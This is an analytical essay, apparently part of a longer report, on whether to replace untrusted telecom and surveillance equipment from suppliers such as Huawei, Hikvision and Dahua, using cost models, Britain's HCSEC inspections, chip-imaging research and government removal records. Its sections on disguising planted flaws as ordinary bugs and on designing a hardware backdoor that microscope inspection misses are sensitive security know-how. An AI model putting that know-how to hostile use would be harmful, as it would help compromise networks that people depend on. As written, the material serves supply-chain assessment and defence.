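Cost of early replacement = R × (1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ)

R is the price of the replacement, r is the discount rate (the yearly return the owner could earn on the money elsewhere) and n is how many years early the owner buys the replacement. Suppose a network costs $10 million to replace and the discount rate is 7 per cent.

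| Years early | Present value of paying on schedule | Extra cost of replacing now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $6.66 million | $3.34 million |
| 4 | $7.63 million | $2.37 million |
| 2 | $8.73 million | $1.27 million |
| 1 | $9.35 million | $0.65 million |

Replacing the network six years early therefore costs about $3.3 million in present value, and two years early about $1.3 million. Large published totals usually look worse because they include the full price of the new equipment, most of which the owner would have paid eventually. The example excludes disruption, any rise in prices, and later replacement cycles. An early replacement brings every later one forward, and with a ten-year equipment life, counting those would roughly double the figures.

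If the owner of the network that would be removed six years early waits four years, it pays the $10 million four years later and saves about $2.4 million in today's money, but it stays exposed for those four years. Each year of delay saves roughly $650,000, valued at the start of that year, so waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss from another year of exposure is smaller than that. If misuse would cost the country $1 billion, the probability of misuse must be below about 0.065 per cent a year, or one in 1,500. If the operator itself would lose only $50 million, waiting is worthwhile for it at any probability below about 1.3 per cent. Between those two probabilities, the operator is better off waiting even though the country would be better off if the network were removed now.

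If the yearly risk and the price of replacement stay the same, each year of delay involves the same trade-off, so the owner does best either to replace the equipment immediately or to wait all six years. A deadline in between needs another justification, such as a shortage of crews or a risk that differs between parts of the network. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, EU governments proposed something similar in September 2026, with deadlines that take account of the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

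Letting equipment age out also assumes that its owner will retire it on schedule. When the planned date arrives, the owner can save another $650,000 by postponing the purchase for a year, and will be tempted to do so whenever repairs cost less than that. The owner will face the same temptation the following year. Stocks of spare parts make postponing easier. In 2020 Huawei told the NCSC that it would set aside enough equipment and spares to meet two British operators' expected needs for five years. The NCSC recommended creating a British capability to maintain Huawei equipment in case sanctions cut off the company's support. These measures would protect phone service but could also keep the equipment in use for longer.

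Owners who retire equipment on time may still buy the next generation from the same supplier. Strand Consult counts about 100 5G networks in the EU, of which roughly 30 kept high-risk suppliers for 35 to 100 per cent of their radio equipment when they upgraded from 4G, although EU governments had been signalling since 2019 that they should change. The upgrade was the cheapest time to switch because those operators were buying new radios anyway, though switching would still have meant retraining staff and making unfamiliar equipment work with what remained. Letting equipment age out therefore requires a ban on buying more from the distrusted supplier, or at least a firm decision by the owner to stop.

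These figures give some support to ageing out, although Strand Consult uses them to argue for compulsory removal. It reports that 60 of the 100 networks used only Samsung, Nokia and Ericsson for their radio equipment at the start of 2026, with about ten more on course to do so. Most of the operators that changed did so during normal upgrades, some under national restrictions, with marginal effect on their finances. The high-risk share across the EU fell from about 45 per cent to about 30 per cent in a few years, according to Strand Consult. Gradual replacement worked for most operators, but it left a large amount of high-risk equipment with those that had decided not to switch.

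### Whether trusted brands are any safer

Defenders of the existing equipment often argue that replacing it would bring little benefit, because hackers also break into equipment from trusted brands. Their best example is Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for the Chinese state-backed group whose break-ins at American carriers became public in late 2024. AT&T, which had avoided Huawei, was among the victims, and by the end of December the White House had counted nine companies hacked. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

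The hackers could break in through American companies' equipment without a Chinese supplier's help. Cisco's security researchers reported in February 2025 that in most of the cases they had investigated, the intruders got into Cisco devices with valid stolen logins. In one case the intruders had probably used a Cisco flaw from 2018, for which a patch had been available for years. They stayed inside one victim's systems for more than three years. In August 2025 security agencies from thirteen countries described related attacks that exploited known flaws in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies had not seen the attackers use any previously unknown flaw.

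These break-ins show that excluding Huawei does not keep Chinese intelligence out of a network, which lowers the value of removal in the break-even calculation. But they do not show that trusted brands are no safer than Huawei, because nobody has published a comparison with similar networks full of Huawei equipment and facing the same attackers. The attackers also needed stolen logins or unpatched machines, which they would not have needed with a supplier's cooperation. Once the victims discovered the intrusion, they could ask Cisco for help without suspecting it of working with the attackers.

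Salt Typhoon also weakens the case for controls. Ordinary precautions such as patching, separate accounts and segmentation would have made the attacks harder, and an operator needs the same precautions if it keeps untrusted equipment. Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, said that one administrator's account at one company gave access to more than 100,000 routers. A carrier that manages trusted suppliers' equipment that way is unlikely to contain equipment from a hostile supplier.

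### The flawed chips that nearly everyone kept

In January 2018 researchers at Google, Graz University of Technology and elsewhere disclosed two sets of flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the processors that run most of the world's computers. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. By measuring how quickly the processor fetched particular data, a malicious program could infer passwords and other data it was not allowed to read. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected designs from Intel, AMD and Arm.

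CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, first recommended the logical remedy, replacing the processor, but soon advised installing updates instead. Hardly anyone could have replaced their processor with a safe one, since almost every available substitute had at least one of the flaws. Owners patched their machines and accepted some loss of speed. Intel's tests that month found a loss of up to 2 per cent on many standard server workloads, but 25 per cent on one storage test. Some of Intel's first patches made computers restart unexpectedly, and the company had to tell customers to stop installing them. Later in 2018 it began selling processors with built-in protection against Meltdown, so the older chips could age out.

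Institutions can therefore live for years with a serious weakness that researchers have publicly demonstrated, and with Spectre and Meltdown they were probably right to. But those were defects that the makers wanted to fix, so customers could install Intel's patches without suspecting Intel of wanting to preserve the flaws. With a high-risk supplier, the patch comes from the company the owner distrusts. Buyers of mobile networks can also turn to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, whereas owners of flawed processors mostly lacked alternatives in 2018.

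## Can inspection settle whether equipment is safe?

Owners would need to trust a supplier much less if they could check everything it sent them. Britain ran the longest test of this idea at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. It opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government, and its staff examined the products that British telephone companies used or planned to use.

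### Who inspected Huawei

Huawei owned and funded the centre, so outsiders could reasonably ask whether the inspectors were free to criticise the company. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes the safeguards. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 had to leave. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. From 2014 the Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. GCHQ had the final say if the board's members disagreed.

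The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre, and they never found a major problem. In 2019, however, Huawei received three reports, all about low-impact issues, before the NCSC and the operators did. In 2020 a contractual matter, which the board did not explain, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. But the published record contains little sign that Huawei softened the centre's findings, which were harsh.

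The centre had just under 40 staff, and the NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. They completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019, then 24 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of them out of the secure building. The NCSC repeatedly called their expertise world-class.

### Matching the code to the network

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. An inspector who has read the source code still has to establish that the binary in the network came from it. The centre tried to do this by compiling Huawei's source code in Banbury and comparing the result with the binary Huawei had shipped. The two had "binary equivalence" if they matched apart from differences the inspectors could explain.

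The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply everything, and by the end of 2017 it had redelivered the code for all the affected products. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had spent about six years reviewing incomplete code. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, and companies ordinarily send customers only what they have paid for, but a company with something to hide could also have left out code.

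Once the inspectors had the code, they found that Huawei could not reliably compile it into the same binary twice. Huawei's compiling computers still held leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of its tools were long out of date, and some could produce different results from the same input. Huawei and the centre worked on four trial products, and by mid-2018 they had one repeatable build, for a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that build, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks lacked. The board concluded in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) that nobody could be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had examined.

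By the end of 2019, however, the centre had matched eight builds, and Huawei had promised to make the check possible from December 2020 for every official release of the carrier products it sold in Britain. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for one country. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the inspectors could not examine one version and apply the result to the rest.

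Even a perfect match has limited value, as the Oversight Board pointed out. It proves that the inspectors read the right code, but the code may still be badly written or insecure.

### Hundreds of flaws

The board never published an exact number of vulnerabilities. Its annual reports give the following picture.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Vulnerabilities and other issues | Board's conclusion |
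|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | "A significant number" | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | No count, but Huawei fixed all that the centre reported | No overall improvement in quality |

The board used "limited assurance" to mean that it could not tell the National Security Adviser that Britain had sufficiently reduced all the risks from Huawei's equipment. The NCSC attributed the increase in vulnerabilities in 2019 to the centre's improving methods and to a few very badly written components, so the increase does not show that the products were getting worse. This explanation is still mildly alarming, because it suggests that the inspectors had missed many flaws in earlier years.

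The software for a 4G base station shows how bad the engineering was. It contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. To repair a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer would have had to find every copy. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. The inspectors also found instructions that replaced safe data-copying functions with unsafe ones but kept the safe-sounding names. The Oversight Board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

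Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) the board credited the company with "sustained progress" on particular faults but saw no overall improvement in the quality of its products. Huawei quoted the report's favourable phrases when Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, asked it to comment.

The board's June 2021 report was the last made public for some time. Nearly two years later, City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing The Telegraph, attributed the decision to stop publishing to Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary at the time. Total Telecom reported that the centre was still working but that it was unclear whether the board still produced a report. Secret inspection results may help a government, but other owners of the same equipment can't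 rely on them.

### Why bad engineering hides intent

The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Li and Soo put this more strongly in the South China Morning Post, writing that the watchdog had "ruled out" state interference as the cause. Huawei (2019) went further, announcing that the board's report "confirms that so-called 'backdoors' in Huawei technology do not exist". But the NCSC's opinion covered only the defects its inspectors had found, not any they had missed.

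A competent saboteur would have good reason to avoid anything that looked like a backdoor. Suppose a programmer leaves out the line that checks the length of an incoming message. An attacker can then send an overlong message that overwrites part of the equipment's memory and perhaps take control. Programmers often leave out this check by accident, and the centre found examples in Huawei's products. If someone left it out on purpose, the code would look the same, and the company could apologise and issue a patch.

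In a well-run company, an investigator might still learn something from records of who wrote the line of code, who approved it and what they said about it. The NCSC wanted Huawei to keep records linking each finished binary to its code and the people who wrote it. Without those records, a planted flaw would be very hard to pick out from the hundreds of similar mistakes in the same products.

An incident in 2019 shows how much the inspectors had to rely on judgment. They found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line broadband equipment, and the NCSC told the company to repair them. Huawei's repair included a new command that switched off the product's backup protections. Such a command would be useful to a saboteur, but the NCSC attributed it to Huawei's poor process for repairing flaws. That explanation is likelier, because a saboteur would be unlikely to hide something in a patch that British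 inspectors were bound to examine. The NCSC could not have ruled out sabotage from the code alone, and its conclusion depended on what it knew about Huawei's habits.

Inspectors do not have to recognise a planted flaw to make it harmless, because Huawei had to repair accidents and sabotage alike. What matters for the safety of the network is the share of flaws they find. If p is the probability that a product contains a planted flaw and d is the probability that inspectors find it, the probability that one remains is

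p × (1 − d)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a supplier has planted a flaw. If inspectors find 40 per cent of such flaws, the chance that one is present and undetected falls to 6 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, they would have to find 90 per cent. A supplier could also plant several flaws. With three planted and a 90 per cent chance of finding each, inspectors would miss at least one 27 per cent of the time. Nobody knows what share of flaws inspectors actually find, because measuring it would require counting the ones nobody has found. Testers of AI models face a worse version of this problem because they cannot read a model's parameters as an engineer reads source code.

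The centre still made British networks safer. An owner with no such centre would have had the same flaws without knowing about them. The board could offer even limited assurance only because the centre knew about Huawei's defects, and that knowledge also gave the government some bargaining power. Normally the centre told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. In 2019 it found one so serious for the country that it delayed giving Huawei the full details until the British side could protect itself. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws the centre found that year.

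### What a microscope can show

In late 2019 the centre began receiving Huawei products whose American components the company had replaced because of US sanctions. The Oversight Board expected that inspecting hardware would take more skill and effort, which might limit the number of products the inspectors could check. Chips are harder to inspect than software because their logic is etched into silicon in features too small for an ordinary microscope to resolve.

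The usual worry is a "hardware Trojan", a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Most companies that design chips send the plans to a separate factory, where a dishonest employee could alter them before production. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether investigators could detect such changes afterwards. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made with technologies ranging from 90 nanometres to a finer 28.

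The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Moos made ten small changes to the plan for each one. Each chip then differed from its plan, as it would if a factory had tampered with the chip. In all, he changed 40 of about 3.4 million logic cells, the small standard blocks from which designers build a chip. The detection team did not know what the changes were or where to look.

The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the plan and cropped out the image of each cell. It searched for working cells where the plan had only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label. The team found 37 of the 40 changes.

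| Chip technology | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where one cell had replaced another. A speck of dust could cover a whole row of cells on that chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Puschner saw "cause for cautious optimism", and his colleague Steffen Becker thought a specialised microscope in a clean room, and probably machine learning, could raise the detection rate. There were few false alarms for so many cells, but someone would have to check each one. The most advanced processors use much finer structures than any of these chips.

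In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method, which averages many examples of each type of cell to remove noise, and found every change. But on all four chips, some cells with different functions looked the same. The researchers used these lookalikes to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor that this kind of inspection would not reveal. More sensitive imaging might distinguish the cells but would cost more, and designers who know about the problem can avoid using them. The 2023 detection rate therefore applies to changes made at random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose changes that are harder to see.

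An ordinary buyer could not repeat the test. A telephone company or a police force has no electron microscope and, more importantly, no plan to compare the chip with, because the designer keeps it secret. The inspection also destroys the chip, so the buyer can only examine a sample and hope the rest are the same. If a factory altered one chip in every hundred in a large shipment, a buyer who destroyed 50 chips chosen at random would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including an altered one, even with a method that detected every alteration. A 95 per cent chance would require about 300 chips. At 36 hours each, imaging them would take 450 days without a break, and Puschner's team examined less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip.

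Both studies also assume that the designer is honest and that any tampering happens at the factory or in transit. That assumption suits a Western company that sends its designs abroad for production, but not a carrier that distrusts Huawei, whose subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips. If the original design included a malicious function, the finished chip would still match the design.

### The Supermicro dispute

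In October 2018, the Bloomberg Businessweek article *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018) alleged that a unit of the Chinese army had hidden tiny chips in servers from the American company Supermicro. It cited two officials who said operatives had inserted the chips during manufacture. Another official said the operation had affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors. The article named Amazon and Apple among the victims. In *The China SuperMicro Hack* (2018), the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver described the alleged operation as "bulk supply-chain sabotage" involving thousands of servers.

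Almost everyone concerned denied Bloomberg's story. *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), lists the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC among them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. Schneier thought such an attack was plausible but did not believe this one had happened. He reasoned that if someone had put malicious chips on circuit boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then, and that a spy could have chosen easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor in network equipment.

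His first argument is strong against the story as Bloomberg told it, because with so many affected companies, many engineers would have had the chance to find a chip, remove it and show it to somebody. It is much weaker against the possibility of a smaller operation. If spies had altered twenty boards and sent them to two chosen customers, the lack of a photograph would be unsurprising.

The denials cannot settle whether the equipment was safe, because a company that finds nothing in its own servers has not checked those it has already thrown away or those that belong to someone else. A sceptic can also point out that the companies had reputations to protect and that the agencies might have had secrets to keep. That suspicion is harder to sustain for the NCSC, which publicly criticised another supplier, Huawei, in the same year.

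Bloomberg's sources could have settled the dispute with one altered board, provided that independent laboratories could examine it and trace its origin, but Supermicro could not produce any object that would prove its innocence. Nvidia has since faced the same difficulty in answering Chinese suspicions of a backdoor in its AI chips. An allegation made without a sample deserves some weight, depending on the accuser's record and access, but it is a poor reason to scrap a working server.

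### The bus in the mountain

The Oslo transport operator Ruter got a clearer answer in 2025 because it asked a narrower question. It tested whether Yutong, the Chinese bus maker, could access a bus remotely and what it could affect if it did. It didn't try to establish whether Yutong had bad intentions or had planted anything. The test, photographed in Sandvika, outside Oslo, on 14 August 2025 (Newsday), showed that Yutong could access the bus and could in theory stop it.

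Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, said the test had taken the operator "from concern to concrete knowledge", according to Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*. That description is fair because a connection is physical, so a tester can find, trace and cut it whatever the maker intends. Ruter could likewise rule out video surveillance by checking what the cameras were connected to.

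Yutong maintains that remote control is "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company says that it keeps data from European buses on Amazon servers in Frankfurt and that only local operators manage functions such as warming the cabin before a journey. The servers' location is relevant to who can read the data, but it doesn't determine who can send the bus an update. Yutong's promise to ask for the operator's approval matters more, and Ruter could check whether the bus enforces this or it is only company policy.

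The other bus in the test, a Dutch one that could not receive updates remotely, was three years older than the Yutong. The difference may therefore have more to do with age than with nationality, and a new European bus might have a similar connection. Yutong differs from European manufacturers in which government could put pressure on it, and a test inside a mountain could not measure that.

Ruter kept the buses. It had already announced firewalls and delayed updates, and it also offered to remove the SIM cards that connect the buses to the mobile network, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Particle News puts the number of Yutong buses in Norway at about 850. It also says that the testers reported security flaws in a Chinese update platform used by Yutong, and that the provider fixed them. Removing a SIM card is cheap, and it is convincing because anyone can see that the card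 is gone. However, the operator then loses remote diagnostics and has to install updates by hand, and it still has to decide whether those updates are safe.

### What evidence would change minds

Inspection can establish specific facts, such as that a camera has no internet connection, that a binary came from the code an inspector read, or that one chip has no visible departure from its plan. It can also make crude backdoors risky for the supplier. In ten years of inspecting Huawei's equipment in Banbury, security-cleared specialists publicly reported no deliberate backdoor. This is evidence in Huawei's favour, although the specialists had incomplete code for the first six years.

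Inspectors cannot rule out a planted flaw that looks like an accidental one, and their findings no longer apply once the supplier changes the product. They also cannot determine from the equipment how the supplier would respond to an order from its government.

People who want to keep the equipment ought to change their minds if inspectors found a function, such as a working secret login, that was in the binary Huawei shipped but not in the source code it gave them. Such a login could hardly be an accident. An authenticated internal order to plant a flaw would be just as damaging. Such evidence could exist, and the work on binary equivalence was partly a way of looking for it. A few hundred more ordinary coding mistakes should not persuade them that Huawei is a spy, but may persuade them that it makes bad software, which can be reason enough to buy from somebody else.

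Advocates of removal are harder to satisfy with a clean test, and reasonably so, because they worry mainly about the supplier's access after the test. Changes that remove this access should persuade them more. An owner could compile the software from code it had reviewed, hold the only key that authorises updates, and show that the network runs for months with no connection to the supplier. This would make misuse less likely without requiring anyone to trust the supplier's character. However, the owner would have to deliver every security patch, and Huawei's build process in 2018 was too disorderly to allow this arrangement. Evidence about the supplier's government could count too, for example if a Chinese company openly refused an intelligence agency's demand and a Chinese court upheld the refusal.

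In Britain, none of this evidence appeared on either side. In 2019 and again in 2020, the NCSC described the centre inspecting Huawei's equipment as part of the best way to manage the company's presence, even as it reported that Huawei's engineering was seriously defective. Inspectors had not found a backdoor when ministers decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks. The ministers were responding to American sanctions that had made future products harder to check.

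## Does disclosure lead to removal? The record of surveillance cameras

Owners cannot remove equipment they don't know they have. Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians have spent years finding out which public buildings have cameras made by the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, often hoping that publishing the findings would get the cameras removed.

If money were the main obstacle to removing untrusted equipment, surveillance cameras should come down soon after someone reveals where they are, because cameras are cheap. In 2016 Mountain Home Air Force Base in Idaho agreed to an $88,290 deal for 189 Hikvision cameras, according to IPVM's *Remove Dahua and Hikvision Gov Installs Required By US House Bill Ban*. That is about $467 per camera, roughly a tenth of what the Montana carrier Nemont expected to spend per customer on replacing its Huawei network.

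The security concern extends beyond what the cameras film. A spokesperson for the security company Genetec told the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay that each camera is also a computer attached to the owner's network. Hikvision, which BusinessDay describes as 42 per cent owned by the Chinese government, says it cannot pass its customers' data to third parties.

### Britain: from a request to a deadline

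In 2022 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that more than 60 per cent of British public bodies used Hikvision or Dahua cameras, and 67 members of Parliament called for a ban. On 24 November the cabinet minister Dowden (2022) announced that government departments must stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to Chinese intelligence law. He only advised departments to keep cameras already in place off their core networks and to "consider whether they should remove and replace" them before the next scheduled upgrade.

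A department that considered removal and decided against it had therefore complied. Fraser Sampson, the government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Tech Monitor that the ban was "the easy bit" and asked for a timeline based on risk. Before the announcement, the work and pensions department had removed its Hikvision cameras, and the health department had cancelled its contract with the company. But the health department was among at least five departments that still used Hikvision equipment in March 2023, according to Big Brother Watch's *Hikvision CCTV cameras discovered at royal Sandringham estate & five Government sites* (2023). The group overstated what Dowden had done when it wrote that ministers had ordered the cameras' removal.

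In June 2023, during debate on a procurement bill in Parliament, the government promised to publish a timeline for removal. The following April, the junior minister Burghart (2024) reported that most sensitive sites had never had such cameras and that about half of the affected sites had replaced theirs. He expected that share to reach 70 per cent by October and every site to finish by April 2025. *Chinese spy cameras ‘in use at Government sites until 2025’* (Corbett, 2024) reports that the prime minister's office denied stalling.

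On 18 November 2025, almost three years after Dowden's statement, the security minister announced that the work was finished. Jarvis (2025) reported in *China-manufactured Surveillance Equipment* that all the sensitive sites "originally identified" had replaced their equipment. He did not give the number of sites or the date when the last one finished, so his statement does not show whether the government met its April deadline. He also did not say whether departments found more cameras after drawing up the original list.

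### Police forces that already knew

Dowden's instruction applied to government departments, and police forces could decide for themselves. In June 2022 Sampson had asked 47 bodies about their cameras: the 43 local forces of England and Wales, two specialist forces, the Ministry of Defence and the National Crime Agency. The results appear in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The use of overt surveillance camera systems in public places* (2023).

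| Survey question | Number of bodies |
|---|---|
| Asked to take part | 47 |
| Replied | 39 |
| Used flagged equipment in internal camera systems | At least 24 |
| Used flagged equipment in external camera systems | At least 18 |
| Used flagged equipment to read number plates | 11 |

Sampson gave the response rate as 91 per cent, but 39 out of 47 is 83 per cent. Greater Manchester Police, Merseyside Police and the National Crime Agency were among those that did not reply, although all the bodies surveyed had answered the two previous surveys. Not all of the 24 were using Chinese brands. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Policing Riddled with Chinese CCTV Cameras* notes that the flagged makers included the American company Honeywell and the Taiwanese company Nuuo. For internal systems, the replies mentioned Hikvision 15 times and Dahua five times.

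The forces answered the survey in the second half of 2022, so it is poor evidence of how they reacted to Dowden's statement, but it does suggest that knowing about the concerns had not been enough to make them remove equipment. Of the 31 bodies that flew drones with cameras, at least 23 knew of concerns about DJI, the Chinese maker, and 11 justified their use by saying that no government restriction prohibited it. Several forces asked for guidance on what to do with their existing equipment. When Tech Monitor asked the government about the survey, a spokesperson pointed to new NCSC advice on assessing suppliers, which was not an instruction to remove anything.

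Five bodies said their foreign-made cameras were not connected to a network. Sampson asked how they installed updates, and he doubted that the police understood everything the new software could do. Bus operators face the same problem with updates if they disconnect their vehicles from the maker.

### Australia: eleven days

In September 2022 James Paterson, an opposition senator, asked Australia's Department of Home Affairs how many Hikvision and Dahua devices the government had. The department could not say, so he asked every federal agency. After six months, their answers added up to at least 913 devices at 254 sites, according to the Newcastle Herald's *Who's watching you*. The devices included intercoms and door-entry systems as well as cameras.

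Paterson published the result on 9 February 2023 under a headline about "CCP spyware", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. His count established who had made the devices, but not that any of them was spying. He did quote Mike Burgess, by then head of the domestic security agency ASIO, as saying that where the cameras' data might end up would be "of great concern".

The defence minister, Richard Marles, promised the same day that wherever the cameras were found, "they're going to be removed". He gave no timeline and warned against overstating the problem (JURIST, *Australia moves to strip Chinese-made security cameras from government buildings*, 2023). By 20 February every department had reportedly decided to find and remove its devices without waiting for the formal advice the government had requested (Whinnett, *Purge grows on China-linked CCTV devices*, 2023).

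This case is the strongest evidence that disclosure works, but Paterson's publication was only one cause of the removal. Defence had looked for cameras in November and December 2022, after news of the British and American restrictions, and it said it had removed every registered system by 2 February, a week before Paterson published. His questions may still have sped up the removal, because the department knew he would make the answers public.

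Earlier publicity had achieved less. In 2018 journalists spotted a Hikvision camera at the Edinburgh air force base in South Australia, and Defence promised to remove it. It did, but replaced it with one from Dahua, a similar supplier, according to *Chinese cameras found in 88 MPs offices*. The department would not explain why.

### Ireland: publication without an instruction

In 2019, researchers raised concerns about Hikvision cameras in Irish government buildings. In February 2023, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the authorities at Leinster House, the seat of the Irish parliament, to remove all Hikvision equipment from government buildings. The Journal's 2025 investigation, *Thousands of controversial Chinese surveillance cameras installed in public places across Ireland*, found that the cameras were still operating inside and outside Leinster House more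 than two years after that request.

The Journal counted more than 700 Hikvision cameras at the few councils that could give an exact number. Meath had 288, Kilkenny 151 and Cavan 135, including some at a courthouse and 15 at a civil defence headquarters that opened in 2024. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin had 400 more. Some hospitals began reviews when they learnt of the concerns, but most said their networks were secure and were not connected to the cloud or to outside monitoring.

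That defence depends on how each owner has set up its cameras. In October 2026 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that hackers were taking over Dahua cameras, even those behind a firewall, through a feature that links them to the maker's cloud service. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* that the attackers could guess the cameras' serial numbers and then try weak passwords or old software flaws. An owner who has switched the feature off is safe from this attack. Ukraine's government institutions and military units still widely use Chinese-made surveillance equipment, even in wartime.

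Many Irish councils told The Journal that they kept their cameras because nobody in national government had advised them not to. Kilkenny asked its supplier about the risk and received a letter from Hikvision saying that its products posed no threat to national security. The Office of Public Works, which manages security systems in government buildings, had Hikvision on its approved list of three camera brands.

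Hikvision also cited the parliament's decision to keep its cameras, and Britain's continued use of them at less sensitive sites, as evidence that they were safe. But neither decision involved a finding that the cameras were safe. Britain's deadline covered sensitive sites because they were the most urgent.

### The United States: look for the cameras or lose the contract

In January 2018 the US army removed five Hikvision cameras from Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri after The Wall Street Journal wrote about the company's links to the Chinese state. IPVM lists several similar episodes, including the removal of cameras from the American embassy in Kabul after one of its own reports. Such publicity tended to affect only the place in the news. Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, which had spent $112,000 on a Hikvision system, appeared in the same IPVM report. More than a year later BusinessDay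 found the cameras still in place, although by then the base planned to evaluate and replace them.

Fort Leonard Wood had a larger effect through Congress. Vicky Hartzler, who then represented the district that includes the fort, proposed the amendment that became Section 889, which bans federal agencies from buying listed equipment and from contracting with companies that use it.

The ban on contracts forces companies to look for the equipment. A company that wants federal work must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses any, and since October 2020 it has had to declare the result every year in the government's contractor database. Servicing the equipment also counts as using it. IPVM gives the example of an installer who no longer sells Hikvision cameras but can't win a security contract with the local veterans' office after occasionally logging in to fix a pizza parlour's old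 ones. A company that makes a false declaration can lose its contract and be fined for each false claim. In 2020 the fine ranged from $11,665 to $23,331.

Even the waivers pushed companies towards removal. The head of an agency could waive either ban once, for up to two years after it took effect, so these waivers all had to end by August 2022. Applicants had to justify the extra time, describe all the listed equipment they used and submit a plan for phasing it out. But the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, can grant waivers with no time limit.

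An American contractor that finds Hikvision cameras in its offices and keeps them loses its federal business, whereas a British department could keep its cameras in 2022 without penalty. But Section 889 does not require the contractor's inquiry to include an audit, and it lets subcontractors keep their cameras as long as the main contractor does not use them. None of the three bans that IPVM describes, on purchases, contracts and grant spending, requires an agency to take down cameras it already owns. In 2019 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, planned to tell its military customers to read the law and decide for themselves whether continued use was appropriate.

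It is unclear how many cameras contractors removed. BusinessDay reported in 2019 that more than a dozen federal agencies had asked one security company for advice, and that about half of them were working on replacements. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* reported on 2 December 2026 that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the American market. The article adds that the company is "not necessarily leaving" the country's security business.

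Official investigators can also keep returning to a case, which newspapers seldom do. In 2024 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, reported that employees had misled a contracting officer to obtain 150 Chinese-made videoconference cameras. The cameras, from Owl Labs, had known security flaws and did not comply with a trade law unrelated to Section 889. The inspector general recommended getting rid of them, but the agency only partly agreed, planning to dispose of the first-generation models and update the software on others. The inspector general accepted this as sufficient in November 2026, according to *Watchdog closes recommendations on GSA's purchase of Chinese-made cameras* (Will, 2026).

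### What keeps cameras hidden

White-labelling can hide a camera's maker even from its owner. Hikvision and Dahua have supplied cameras to scores of Western brands. In 2018 IPVM estimated that American government buildings contained thousands of relabelled devices, but it based the estimate on the size of the brands involved, not on an investigation. Hikvision still sends software updates to the resellers, according to BusinessDay. Section 889 covers relabelled products, but a contractor can unknowingly break it if an installer does not say who made the cameras.

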